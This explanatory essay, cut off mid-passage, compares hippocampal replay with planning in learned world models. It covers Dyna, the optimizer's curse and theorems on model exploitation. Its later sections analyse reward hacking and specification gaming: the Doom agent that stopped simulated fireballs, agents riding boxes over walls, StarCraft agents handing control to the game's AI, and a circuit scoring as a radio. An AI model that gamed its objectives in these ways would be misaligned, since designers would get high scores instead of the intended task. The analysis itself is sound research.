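# What hippocampal replay research suggests about planning inside learned world models

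## What are hippocampal replay and learned world models?

Hippocampal replay is a pattern of brain activity in which neurons in the hippocampus, a structure mammals need for normal memory, fire in a rapid sequence that traces a path through an environment. It happens mostly while an animal rests or sleeps. A learned world model is a part of some artificial agents that is built from data and predicts what will follow an action. Researchers compare the two because both may help with the same problem.

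Learning from real experience is slow. A rat that has found food once would need many more trips to learn the best route by trial and error, and each trip takes energy and carries risk. A robot that practices a movement wears out its joints. An animal or machine that can generate experience internally learns more from each real trip, but the generated experience is only as good as the model that produces it. An agent may even prefer an action because its model misjudges the consequences, a failure researchers call model exploitation.

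Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world in their minds. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) traces a line from Craik's idea to Dyna, an early learning architecture that is still the clearest example of how simulated experience can train an agent.

### Place cells, ripples and sweeps

A place cell is a hippocampal neuron that fires when the animal is in a particular location, called the cell's place field. Different cells have different fields, so the joint activity of many cells gives an accurate estimate of where a moving animal is. As a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire one after another in the order of their fields. Later, when the rat sleeps or pauses, some of the same cells fire in that order again, but within a fraction of a second.

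Wilson and McNaughton found early evidence for this by recording 50 to 100 place cells at a time in rats while they foraged and while they slept before and afterward. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) recounts that cells with overlapping fields fired together in the sleep after foraging but not in the sleep before it. This suggested that the pattern came from the day's experience.

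Most replay coincides with sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of activity that last 40 to 120 milliseconds and oscillate 140 to 250 times a second in rodents. According to *Human hippocampal ripples tune cortical responses based on predicted uncertainty* (2026), every mammalian brain that researchers have investigated has them. Some experiments use ripples as a convenient stand-in for replay, but Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, recorded rats in an open arena and found some replay without ripples. When ripples did occur, they clustered at particular points along the replayed path, regardless of where the rat was. An experiment that suppresses ripples therefore leaves some replay intact, and it may also disturb things other than replay.

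Replay can follow a path in the order the animal travelled it (forward replay) or backwards (reverse replay). Reverse replay cannot simply repeat earlier firing. Many place cells on a narrow track respond to only one direction of travel, so the backward sequence never occurs during ordinary running. Diba and Buzsáki saw mostly forward replay before rats set off and mostly reverse replay when they stopped for a reward. They took forward replay to serve planning and reverse replay to serve learning. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues note that later work has made this division less clear.

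A moving animal shows a different kind of sequence. While a rat runs, its hippocampus oscillates at roughly 4 to 12 cycles a second, a pattern called the theta rhythm. Within a single cycle, place cells can fire in an order that runs ahead of the rat's actual position, which is called a theta sweep. *The hippocampus as a generative model* (Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues, 2026) describes sweeps that run forward on a track and alternate between left and right in an open field. *Replay and representation dynamics in the hippocampus of freely flying bats* (Forli, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports similar sweeps in bats that had no continuous theta rhythm. Their sweeps were synchronized with their wing beats instead.

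### Decoding a path from spikes

Researchers have to infer the replayed path from the raw recording, and every claim about what an animal replays depends on how they do this. They first measure how often each cell fires at each position while the animal runs. Then they search the rest periods for candidate events, which are either ripples or short bursts in which the cells' combined firing rate rises well above its average.

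They cut each candidate into windows of about 10 milliseconds and calculate, for each window, how probable each position is given the spikes. Suppose cell *i* normally fires at rate fᵢ(x) when the animal is at position x, and produces nᵢ spikes in a window of length τ. If the cells fire independently, spike counts follow a Poisson distribution and no position is more likely in advance, then

P(x | spikes) ∝ ∏ᵢ fᵢ(x)^nᵢ × exp(−τ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)).

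A spike raises the probability of the places where that cell usually fires, and silence lowers the probability of places where many cells should be active. A replay event appears as a peak in probability that shifts position from one time window to the next.

The last step is to test whether chance could produce the same pattern. Researchers commonly fit a straight line to the moving peak, which assumes constant speed, and then scramble the data, for instance by assigning spikes to the wrong cells. They repeat this at least 100 times and check how often the scrambled data fit a line as well as the real data do. Some scrambles make the test too easy to pass, because real neurons do not fire independently. *The role of experience in prioritizing hippocampal replay* (2023) therefore counted only events that lasted at least 100 milliseconds and passed three different scrambles.

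The choice of method can change the result. In the bats, 71% of replays ran forward when Forli and colleagues looked at the order of the spikes, and 57% when they decoded positions.

The speed of replay has been harder to establish than its duration. A typical replay event in rats lasts 100 to 300 milliseconds and covers its path about 20 times faster than the rat did. But Denovellis, Gillespie and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay of experience at real-world speeds*, reported replay at about the animal's own pace. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay*, argue that the usual method confounds an event's speed with its coherence, since fast events tend to pass the significance test even when they are not very coherent. Their method estimates steady drift and random jitter separately. Applied to four rats on a straight track, it classed only about 5% of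 ripples as stationary, and the moving events generally went much faster than the animal, which favours the older view of replay speed for simple tracks.

In bats, replays had a median duration of 358 milliseconds, and flight length made little difference. Replays of flights averaging 5.9 metres took about as long as replays of flights averaging 11 metres, because replays of longer flights ran faster.

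### A maze of six squares

The terms for the other half of the comparison come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from reward. A small maze can introduce them. It has six squares in two rows, with A, B and C above D, E and F. The agent starts at A, and there is food at C. Walls separate B from C and B from E, so B is a dead end and the only route to the food is A, D, E, F, C.

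The agent's *state* is the square it occupies. Its *actions* are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. It receives a reward of 1 for entering C and 0 for every other move, and the trial ends when it reaches the food. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state.

The *value* of a state is the total future reward the agent can expect from it, with later rewards counting for less. This *discounting* works by multiplication: each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, written γ. With γ = 0.9, food one move away is worth 1, food two moves away 0.9, and food three moves away 0.81. Under the best policy the maze has these values:

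| A (start): 0.73 | B (dead end): 0.66 | C (food) |
|---|---|---|
| D: 0.81 | E: 0.90 | F: 1.00 |

The discount factor also sets an effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter to the agent. It equals 1/(1 − γ), or ten steps here.

Actions have values too. Moving down from A is worth 0.73, while moving right into the dead end is worth 0.59, because the agent must come back out. An agent that stores these values and picks the action with the largest one is *model-free*. A *model-based* agent consults a model of what each action leads to.

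For this maze, a world model could be a plain table with entries such as "right from D leads to E, reward 0". This fits the narrow definition for reinforcement learning in *World Models*, where Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a learned function that predicts the next state and another that predicts the reward. Elsewhere in AI, the term now covers general-purpose simulators, including some that generate video, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* finds no consensus on what a world model should predict or how to build one. The narrow definition is more useful for replay because it ties the model to actions and their consequences.

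### The Dyna loop

Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, from 1990, uses one learning process for both real and simulated experience. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes a system that works alternately on the world and on a learned model of it. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter in Sutton and Barto's textbook, sets out a version called Dyna-Q, in which each cycle goes as follows.

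1. **Act.** The agent in square D moves right, arrives in E and receives a reward of 0.
2. **Update values.** It adjusts the stored value Q of moving right from D. With s for the old state, a for the action, r for the reward and s′ for the new state, the rule is Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and α sets how far the value moves at each update.
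3. **Update the model.** It records that right from D leads to E with a reward of 0.
4. **Simulate.** It picks at random a square it has visited and an action it has tried there, and looks up the predicted result.
5. **Update values again.** It applies the rule from step 2 to the simulated move, as if the move had really happened.

The agent repeats steps 4 and 5 a fixed number of times before its next real move.

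Suppose the agent has wandered to the food once, with all values starting at zero and α set to 1. Only the value of moving up from F has changed, from 0 to 1, because every earlier move led to a square whose value was still zero. Without simulation, the agent needs three more direct trips to spread value back through E and D to A. With simulation, three updates can do this before the agent takes another step, if it happens to draw the right moves in the right order. Right from E becomes 0.9, then right from D becomes 0.81, then down from A becomes 0.73. Updating D before E would change nothing, so the efficient order starts at the food and works backwards, as reverse replay does.

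Sutton tested a closely related system on a 6-by-9 grid with barriers. With 100 simulated moves for every real one, it generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip, far sooner than the same system without simulation. Kaelbling and colleagues' survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) reports a comparison on another maze, where ordinary Q-learning, which uses only steps 1 and 2, needed 531,000 real steps to reach the best policy. Dyna needed only 62,000, but it made about 3 million value updates, nearly six times as many as Q-learning. The extra computation is worthwhile when real experience is harder to get than computation. These mazes suited Dyna, though, because they did not change during learning and the model never held a wrong entry.

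### Simulating beforehand and at the moment of choice

Dyna runs its simulations before the agent needs to act. When the agent acts, it looks up its stored values, and no planning comes between perception and action, as Sutton writes in the abstract of *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991). Much larger systems now use the same approach. Zidan and colleagues describe how Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents entirely inside simulations that a neural network had learned to produce, a method that the Dreamer family of agents later developed much further. This method is usually called training in imagination, and each simulated sequence of states and actions is called a rollout.

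An agent can also simulate when it has to choose a move. At A, it runs the model forward along each option, compares the outcomes and makes the move that leads to the best one. It then typically discards most of the calculation and plans again from the next square. Chess programs work like this, and so does DeepMind's MuZero, which searches ahead with a learned model before each move.

The effect of a model error depends on when the agent uses the model. If the agent simulates at the moment of choice, an error distorts that decision and recurs whenever the agent uses the same part of the model. If the agent trains on simulations beforehand, the error enters its stored values and stays there until later updates overwrite it, even if someone has repaired the model in the meantime. Simulating at the moment of choice also takes time when the agent may have little to spare. Training can use idle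 periods, but the agent may rehearse situations that never arise.

When a rat pauses at a junction, it is hard to tell whether its hippocampal activity reflects planning the next turn or learning from earlier ones, and a decoded path alone is not enough to distinguish them.

### Analogy and testable claims

Some neuroscientists go beyond comparing replay to simulation and call the hippocampus a generative model, which in statistics means a model that represents the hidden causes of data and can produce new data. Nalluru and colleagues argue that the hippocampus does both. It infers a hidden cause, such as being in a certain place, from sights and smells. Some of its neurons, called splitter cells, fire differently at the same spot depending on whether the rat is about to turn left or right, so they must reflect more than the sensory input there. During rest, the hippocampus generates replay,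 which is sequences of activity with no matching sensory input. A map could store the same locations, but something else would have to generate paths from it.

Their proposal also shows that "learning from simulated experience" can mean two things. They cite the Helmholtz machine, an artificial network that learns from real data in a "wake" phase and from data it generates in a "sleep" phase. The sleep phase trains the network to recognise causes, while Dyna's simulated moves train values, which guide behaviour. Replay might do either or both, so evidence that it does one doesn't show that it does the other.

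Much of the comparison between replay and Dyna is still analogy. Researchers record spikes and decode them into positions, but a Dyna transition also contains an action and a reward, which the standard decoder does not recover. Calling a replay event a rollout describes it in terms from reinforcement learning, and no single recording could show that description to be wrong. Mattar and Lengyel (2022), in *Planning in the brain*, reviewed neural and behavioural data from many decision tasks and found that the brain represents future states in a way that fits one broad class of planning algorithms, which are focused, limited in depth, and serial. They judged the data insufficient to settle more detailed questions about the algorithm.

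Other parts of the comparison can be tested. If replay performs steps 4 and 5, then preventing it should slow learning. Rats did learn spatial tasks more slowly when researchers electrically disrupted ripples, but Ólafsdóttir and colleagues point out that disturbing the ripple state, rather than the loss of replay itself, may have caused the slowdown.

*Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* (2025) tested the idea with a computational model. It fitted Q-learning to the choices of six rats and then added simulated replay between sessions. The model predicted the rats' behaviour better when replay favoured moments at which the reward differed from expectation. Neither random replay nor replay that favoured high expected reward improved the predictions. This is evidence about which learning rule fits the rats' behaviour, but it does not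 show that the rats learned from their own replay.

De Lavilléon and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether brain activity at rest can change behaviour, which the Ólafsdóttir review describes. They gave sleeping animals rewarding brain stimulation whenever one chosen place cell fired. When the animals woke and explored, they spent more time in that cell's place field, so the place had gained value while they slept. However, the experimenters supplied the reward and tied it to a single cell, which leaves open whether natural replay sequences produce learning in the same way.

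## How does an agent come to exploit errors in its own model?

An agent that trains on simulated experience looks for behaviour that its model scores highly. Behaviour can score highly because it works or because the model is wrong about it. The agent cannot tell which from the model alone, so a more thorough search also finds more behaviour that the model overrates.

### The fireball experiment

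The best-known early case is an experiment that Ha and Schmidhuber published in 2018, first in *World Models* and later that year in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. They trained an agent for a scene from the shooting game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. The agent's reward was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counted as solved if the agent averaged more than 750 steps over 100 trials.

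The agent had three parts. One neural network compressed each frame of the game into 64 numbers. A second predicted a probability distribution for the next 64 numbers and whether the player was about to die. Both learned from 10,000 trials of random play. The third part, the controller, chose each move from the compressed frame and the second network's internal state. It was a linear formula with 1,088 adjustable weights, while the two networks together had about six million. An evolutionary algorithm tested 64 controllers at a time, scored each by its average over 16 simulated trials, and shifted the next batch towards the better ones. The controller did not play the real game until its training was over.

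In the first experiments, the controller found a way of moving that, in some trials, stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that put it out. These movements do not have the same effect in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that their model only approximated the game and did not even keep the number of monsters right. The controller could also read the model's internal state, as if a player could see the game engine's memory.

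To counter this, the researchers made the simulated game more random. A setting called temperature controls how the program samples from the predicted distribution. At low temperature it almost always picks the most likely outcome, and at high temperature it picks unlikely outcomes more often. The researchers trained agents at five temperatures and then tested them in the real game. The table shows the average number of steps survived, with the spread between trials after the ± sign.

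| Temperature | In the model | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

An agent making random moves survived 210 steps on average in the real game, and the best earlier entry on a public leaderboard survived 820. The agents trained at the two lowest temperatures scored almost perfectly in the model but did no better than random play in the real game.

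Randomness helped for two reasons. The model represented the future as a mixture of alternatives, such as a monster firing or holding still. At a temperature of 0.1, the simulation never switched to the alternative in which a fireball forms, whatever the agent did, so the agent could not learn to dodge. Higher temperatures brought the fireballs back. They also made fireballs move less predictably, so tricks that depended on the model's exact response worked less often, but staying well clear of fireballs still worked. At 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, so the agent did better there than in training. At 1.30, the model was so hard that the agent learned less from it.

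The lowest temperature is a doubtful example of exploitation, though. If no monster ever fires, every policy scores well, so the agent has not found a flaw that other policies miss, whereas the controller that put out fireballs did. Scores alone are not enough to tell whether the model overrates every policy or one policy takes advantage of a particular error.

This remedy also requires trials in the real game to choose the temperature. Scores inside the model fell steadily as the temperature rose, so 0.1 looked like the best setting, and only real trials showed that 1.15 was better. Later methods target the model's errors more directly by keeping rollouts short, penalising uncertain predictions or correcting the model with new data. *World Models* compares hippocampal replay to agents that repeatedly gather experience and retrain, but does not present it as a protection against exploitation.

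### The selection effect

Reading the model's internal state made exploitation easier for the Doom agent, but an agent can exploit a model's errors just by choosing the best of many imperfect estimates.

Suppose an agent compares several policies that are all truly worth 0. Its model estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error that averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The agent picks the policy with the highest estimate, which is usually one that the model overrates. With n policies, the winner's expected estimate is the expected largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution,

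E(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx,

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) shows how to evaluate this integral numerically. It gives 0.85 for 3 policies, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Since the agent actually receives 0 each time, the whole amount is disappointment. The growth slows down but does not stop, and a million policies give about 4.9.

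Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where people rank projects by estimated value. They also simulated options that differ in true value, and the figures here come from their 2007 correction. With three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85. If the true values lie one standard deviation of error apart, it falls to 0.54, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, it is 0.07. The effect is therefore strongest among options of similar value, and a search that tries many small variations on one policy produces many such options.

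Disappointment does not always mean a bad choice. Suppose the true values of the policies also vary, with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of 10 policies then appears to be worth 2.18 and is really worth 1.09, while the best-looking of 1,000 appears to be worth 4.58 and is really worth 2.29. The longer search roughly doubles both the disappointment and the real value. Halving every estimate would remove the disappointment without changing the choice. Smith and Winkler recommend a correction of this kind, which uses Bayesian statistics to pull estimates towards what was plausible beforehand.

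An agent makes worse choices when its model is more accurate about some policies than others. Suppose one familiar policy is worth 1 and the model estimates it exactly, while every unfamiliar policy is worth 0 and is estimated with an error whose standard deviation is 1. In this example, searching more policies makes the agent more likely to choose a worse one. The chance that at least one unfamiliar policy looks better than the familiar one is 16% when the agent considers one, 82% when it considers ten, and practically certain when it considers 1,000.

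Learned models tend to be most accurate where they have the most data. Ha and Schmidhuber trained their model on data from random play. They explain that a policy that fools the model usually does so by visiting states unlike those in the training data.

The numbers above apply only if errors are independent, and in real models they are not. Two policies that pass through the same wrongly modelled doorway share its error, so 1,000 policies may offer far fewer than 1,000 independent chances of a large mistake. But learning algorithms modify the policies that score well instead of drawing new ones at random, so once an error slightly raises a policy's score, that policy's successors can exploit the error further.

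Running more simulations of each policy does not solve the problem. The Doom controllers' scores were averages over 16 trials, which reduced the effect of luck, but all 16 came from the same model. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for REINFORCE, a standard method that adjusts a policy towards actions that earned more reward. Random noise in the predicted rewards averages out over many rollouts, but a systematic bias remains however many the agent generates. Comparing fewer candidates reduces the selection effect, which may matter for animals if they simulate only a few options before choosing.

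An agent can exploit errors in its model without intending to. Ha and Schmidhuber call their agent's behaviour cheating, but the controller was a linear formula, and nothing in its inputs distinguished the simulated game from the real one. The evolutionary algorithm favoured controllers that scored well, even when they did so by exploiting the model's errors.

### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

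A model can be wrong about every policy and still lead the agent to the best one, provided it puts the policies in the right order. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, therefore define exploitation by ranking. Let J(π) be the true value of a policy π, averaged over the possible starting states, and Ĵ(π) its value according to the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

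J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

Suppose the model of the six-square maze is missing the wall between B and C. It predicts that an agent can get from A through B to the food in two moves, which is worth 0.9 with a discount factor of 0.9. The real route through D, E and F is worth only 0.73, so an agent that follows the model chooses the shortcut. It goes to B and pushes against the wall forever, which is worth 0.

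Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that reversals like this are almost unavoidable when the agent can choose from a large set of policies. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state, and a set is "large" if it contains some region in which every small change to those probabilities gives another policy in the set. On such a set, a model avoids exploitation only if it ranks all the policies in their true order or gives them all the same value, in which case it offers no guidance. The theorem excludes tasks in which all policies are truly equal. Limiting the agent to near-optimal policies does not remove the problem, and neither does limiting it to nearly deterministic ones.

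The proof compares the gradients of the true value and the model's predicted value at each policy. Each gradient points in the direction of policy change that raises its value fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions, some change to the policy raises one value and lowers the other. A small step in that direction and a small step the opposite way then give two policies, one with the higher true value and the other with the higher predicted value. The true and predicted rankings can avoid such conflicts only if the gradients point the same way everywhere, and in that case the rankings are provably identical.

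The same picture shows that a reversed pair may have little effect on a trained agent. If the gradients differ by 10 degrees in a plane, 20 of the 360 degrees of possible directions raise one value and lower the other, so reversed pairs exist. But an agent that follows the model's gradient moves in a direction only 10 degrees from the best real one, so a small step still improves its real performance. The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists somewhere in the set, but not that training will reach it or that the difference in value is large enough to matter.

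In the maze, a model can rank two policies in the wrong order without doing harm. Suppose it has all the walls right but predicts that one move in ten fails and leaves the agent where it is. It underrates every route but still ranks the direct one first, so an agent trained on it would walk straight to the food. The model can wrongly order two clumsy policies, one that often wastes moves in A and one that occasionally wastes a move in every square, but their values can differ by less than a thousandth.

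The theory is less complete for finite sets of policies. Bhamidipaty and colleagues looked for conditions under which some imperfect but informative model is safe from exploitation, and found no general guarantee that such a model exists. Their counterexample is less worrying than it sounds, because it is a task with three policies that every possible model ranks correctly, so no imperfect ranking can arise.

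### How far ahead can an agent safely plan?

Since some reversals are negligible, the authors also ask when a model can avoid large ones. They allow a tolerance ε, and count a reversal only if the model and reality each prefer their own choice by more than ε. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. The model's error δ is the largest share of probability that it assigns to the wrong next states, taken over every state and action. No reversal larger than ε is possible as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

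H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For ε = 1, a tolerance equal to one step of maximum reward, this simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A model that misplaces at most 1% of the probability (δ = 0.01) is safe up to 11 steps, and one with δ = 0.0001 is safe up to 101 steps, so making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon only about ninefold.

The square root appears because a longer horizon gives the model more steps at which to go wrong and leaves more reward at stake after each mistake, so the possible error in value grows roughly with δ times the square of the horizon. The result also depends on how one sets the tolerance. A tolerance of one step of reward is an eleventh of the largest possible total at a horizon of 11, but only about a hundredth at 101. If the tolerance stays at an eleventh of the total, the same formula gives a horizon of 1,001 steps for δ = 0.0001.

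A task with two states shows that no better guarantee is possible without further assumptions. One state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other is a trap with no reward and no exit. In reality, the first action keeps the agent in the rewarding state, and the second drops it into the trap with probability δ. The model has the two actions swapped. With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 11, always taking the first action really yields a return of 11 and always taking the second yields 10, while the model predicts the opposite. The difference is exactly 1 in both the real task and the model, and any longer horizon pushes it past the tolerance.

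Most tasks are less severe than that one, and the formula can be far too conservative for them because it uses the model's worst error anywhere. In the maze, the missing wall alone raises δ to its maximum of 1, although the model's other 19 entries are correct. An agent that never went near B could be safe over a long horizon, but the formula does not account for where the agent goes. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that sets each state's planning horizon according to the errors around it, and reports that this made policy learning significantly more efficient.

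Timor and colleagues derived a different worst-case guarantee, a limit on the gap between predicted and real returns, and tested it on 525 combinations of task, policy and flawed model. The limit held every time, but at the median it was about 65 times larger than the actual gap. This is a reason not to read H as the point where planning starts to fail, although the test doesn't show how loose the safe-horizon formula itself is.

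The theorems also require a finite number of states and actions, so they do not directly cover the Doom model, which worked with continuous numbers and incomplete views of the game. The error measure δ would also be a poor fit. If an object has only one possible next position in reality and only one in the model, and the two differ by a millimetre, δ is already 1. Timor and colleagues instead measure the distance between the predicted and real states, so a near miss counts as a small error.

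Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) had earlier found, in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, that a shorter horizon can improve real performance when the agent estimates its model from limited data. They let the agent plan with a different discount factor from the one used to evaluate it. If the planning discount is 0, only immediate reward counts, so the same policy is best whatever the model predicts about later states (unless rewards are tied). As the discount rises, more policies can be best under some model, reaching at least 256 of the 1,024 policies in a task with 10 states and 2 actions. A longer horizon therefore increases the number of policies that model errors could make look best, much as a larger pool of candidates does in the selection effect.

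They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated tasks of that size. The agent estimated a model from between 5 and 50 short sequences of random moves, then planned with various discount factors. They scored its performance with a discount factor of 0.99, which gives a horizon of 100 steps. Planning with that full horizon made real performance worse. The best discount factor for planning was on average no more than about 0.65, a horizon of roughly three steps, and rose as the agent got more data.

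Three steps would be too few for many tasks. In these random tasks, each action could lead to any of five states, so the effects of a choice faded quickly and the agent lost little by ignoring the distant future. In the maze, looking only two moves ahead from A doesn't reach the food. A short horizon protects the agent from errors in long predictions, but the agent also loses whatever those predictions got right.

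### Model exploitation and reward hacking

In model exploitation, the agent does badly because its model is wrong about what will happen, whereas in reward hacking it does well by the stated reward but badly by what the designer wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour. It places the Doom agent among systems that pursued the stated goal through flaws in their environment. The same group includes agents that learned to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator and found they could ride on top of a box to get over their opponents' walls. A programmer wrote that simulator, while the Doom simulation was learned, but in both cases the agents' success depended on physics that the real task does not have.

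Whether a problem counts as reward hacking or a flaw in the environment can depend on how people fix it. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that were supposed to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agents left the area where they had control, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought well for them. The researchers changed the boundary, so the collection counts this as a flaw in the environment. If they had penalised the agents for leaving, it would have counted as reward hacking.

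Bhamidipaty and colleagues make the relation precise by defining both failures the same way. In reward hacking, as Skalse and colleagues defined it in 2022, the world stays fixed and two reward functions rank a pair of policies differently. Every case of model exploitation can then be translated into a case of reward hacking. The translation uses the two policies that the model ranks wrongly and counts how often each one takes each action in each state in the real world, with later visits counting for less. The new reward is the worse policy's counts minus the better policy's counts. In the maze, it would reward the agent for pushing against the wall at B and penalise it for taking the route to the food. With a perfect model and this bad reward, the agent would prefer the same useless behaviour that it preferred when the wall was missing from its model.

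Some reward errors, however, cannot be translated into model errors. For example, a designer may want an agent to press the first of two buttons but specify a reward for pressing the second. The reward depends only on which button the agent presses, so the model's predictions about later states make no difference. A model error therefore could not cause this mistake, nor could improving the model correct it.

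When the agent acts in the real environment, model exploitation shows up as a drop in reward, as when the Doom agent went from 2,086 steps to 193. Reward hacking may cause no drop, because the agent receives the stated reward, just as the model predicted. An agent that compares its predictions with what happens can therefore detect model exploitation but miss reward hacking.

Many agents that train in imagination learn to predict rewards as well as states, which adds another source of error. Timor and colleagues account for this error separately in their limit, multiplying it by the effective horizon, so being wrong by 0.01 per step can add up to 1 over a horizon of 100. Real experience can expose the mistake when the predictor overrates an action compared with the stated reward, but if the stated reward is badly chosen and the predictor matches it, there is no prediction error to find.

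The same point applies to an experiment that used no model. Dharna and colleagues describe how Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm in 2002 to design an electronic circuit that would produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles a second. They tested each design in physical hardware and scored its output over periods of two milliseconds. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score without producing a stable signal of its own. It worked as a radio receiver, picking up and amplifying signals from nearby computers. Dharna and colleagues class this as exploiting the environment, but it is reward hacking by Bhamidipaty and colleagues' definitions. The circuit ran in the real world and only the scoring rule was wrong, so a perfect simulation of the laboratory would have given it the same high score.

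## Does replay simulate paths the animal has never taken?

Replay sometimes traces paths that an animal has never run, but in most recorded cases the animal had already covered each stretch of the path, and only the combination was new. A Dyna-Q agent can likewise combine moves it has tried into a route it has never followed. If a world model also predicts the results of untried moves, a planner is more likely to exploit the model's errors.

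### Shortcuts on a figure-eight maze

Anoopum Gupta and colleagues published the best-known example in 2010. IGERT, the American training programme that supported Gupta, describes the experiment in its summary *Hippocampal Replay Isn't Just Rehearsal*. Rats ran up the central stem of a figure-eight maze, turned left or right at the top and came back round the outside, stopping at feeding stations on the way. Depending on the session, they had to turn left every time, turn right every time, or alternate. Each rat ran two sessions a day, with a different rule in each.

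While the rats paused to eat, some of their replays ran along the top of the maze from the left corner to the right. The rats had never made that trip, because every lap went outward from the stem to one corner or the other. These replays joined two familiar pieces of the maze, one of them in reverse.

A plain Dyna-Q table could not produce this path, because the rats had never run from the left corner towards the stem. The rats may have known that the passage worked in both directions, but Pfeiffer (2018) describes a simpler mechanism in *The content of hippocampal “replay”*. In one densely interconnected part of the hippocampus, two cells that fire close together strengthen their connections both ways, whichever fired first. After a single lap, activity could run backward along the track as easily as forward, even if the animal could only run forward.

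The shortcut doesn't require a search for shorter routes either. In *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, a simulated agent ran fixed laps on a similar maze and then reactivated its stored experiences partly at random, which also produced shortcuts.

Gupta's rats also replayed places they had not visited recently. A rat that had run only left laps in its first session and only right laps in its second was more likely to replay the left loop while it sat on the right. Gupta's thesis, *Behavioral Correlates of Hippocampal Neural Sequences*, suggests that such replay helps build and maintain a map of the whole maze. It could also be ordinary recall, since the rats had explored both sides in training. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* explains replay of the far side with a model of memory retrieval that had stored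 both sides.

### A reward behind a barrier

A stricter test uses a place the animal has seen but never entered. Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues (2015), in *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, built a T-shaped track and put a row of wooden bars across the stem just before the junction. Four rats ran 20 laps on the stem and could see both arms through the bars. An experimenter then put food at the end of one arm, and the rats had at least ten minutes to look at it before they rested for an hour or more. The researchers removed the bars and let the rats run on the arms only after this rest.

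The researchers used those later runs to map where each of the 212 recorded place cells fired on the arms. They then searched the earlier rest periods for events in which the cells had fired in the same order or in reverse.

| Rest period | Arm | Events | Matching the later order | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the track | Later baited | 1,307 | 4.74% | 4.56% |
| Before seeing the track | Never baited | 1,670 | 4.31% | 3.80% |
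| After seeing the food | Baited | 1,628 | 7.37% | 4.86% |
| After seeing the food | Not baited | 1,657 | 4.41% | 4.22% |

Matches clearly exceeded chance only for the baited arm, and only after the rats had seen the food. The effect is small. The researchers found 120 matches among the 1,628 events, and chance would give about 79, so the finding depends on about 41 extra events in four rats. One rat supplied only 9 of the matches.

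The journal's referees worried about this and at first rejected the paper. They argued that the matching method, which uses only the first spike from each cell, could produce false positives, and they asked for Bayesian decoding, which uses every spike. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues ran that analysis on the three rats with enough cells. It gave 7.64% for the baited arm and 4.78% for the other, close to the original figures. They also withdrew the claim that the sequences were plans for reaching the food, because matching events were about as likely to lead away from the food as towards it.

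Another explanation involves no simulation. Dragoi and Tonegawa reported in 2011 that firing sequences recorded before a mouse enters a new track can match the order in which its place cells later fire there, which researchers call preplay. The hippocampus may already hold a stock of sequences and assign one to each new place. If so, seeing food could have led it to assign a sequence to the baited arm before the rats entered it. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues found no preplay of the stem before the rats first ran on it, but they leave this explanation open.

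### Random walks after foraging

A narrow track has few possible paths, so a replay of any of them looks much like a memory. In *Hippocampal reactivation of random trajectories resembling Brownian diffusion* (2019), Stella, Baracskay and colleagues instead used an open circular arena 1.2 metres across. Four rats chased scattered food pellets there and then rested in a separate box. The researchers recorded 100 to 383 probable pyramidal cells (the type that includes place cells) in each rat and decoded 2,033 events during ripples.

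They then measured how far the decoded position had moved after a time *t*. For many kinds of movement, the average distance follows a power law,

distance ∝ t^α.

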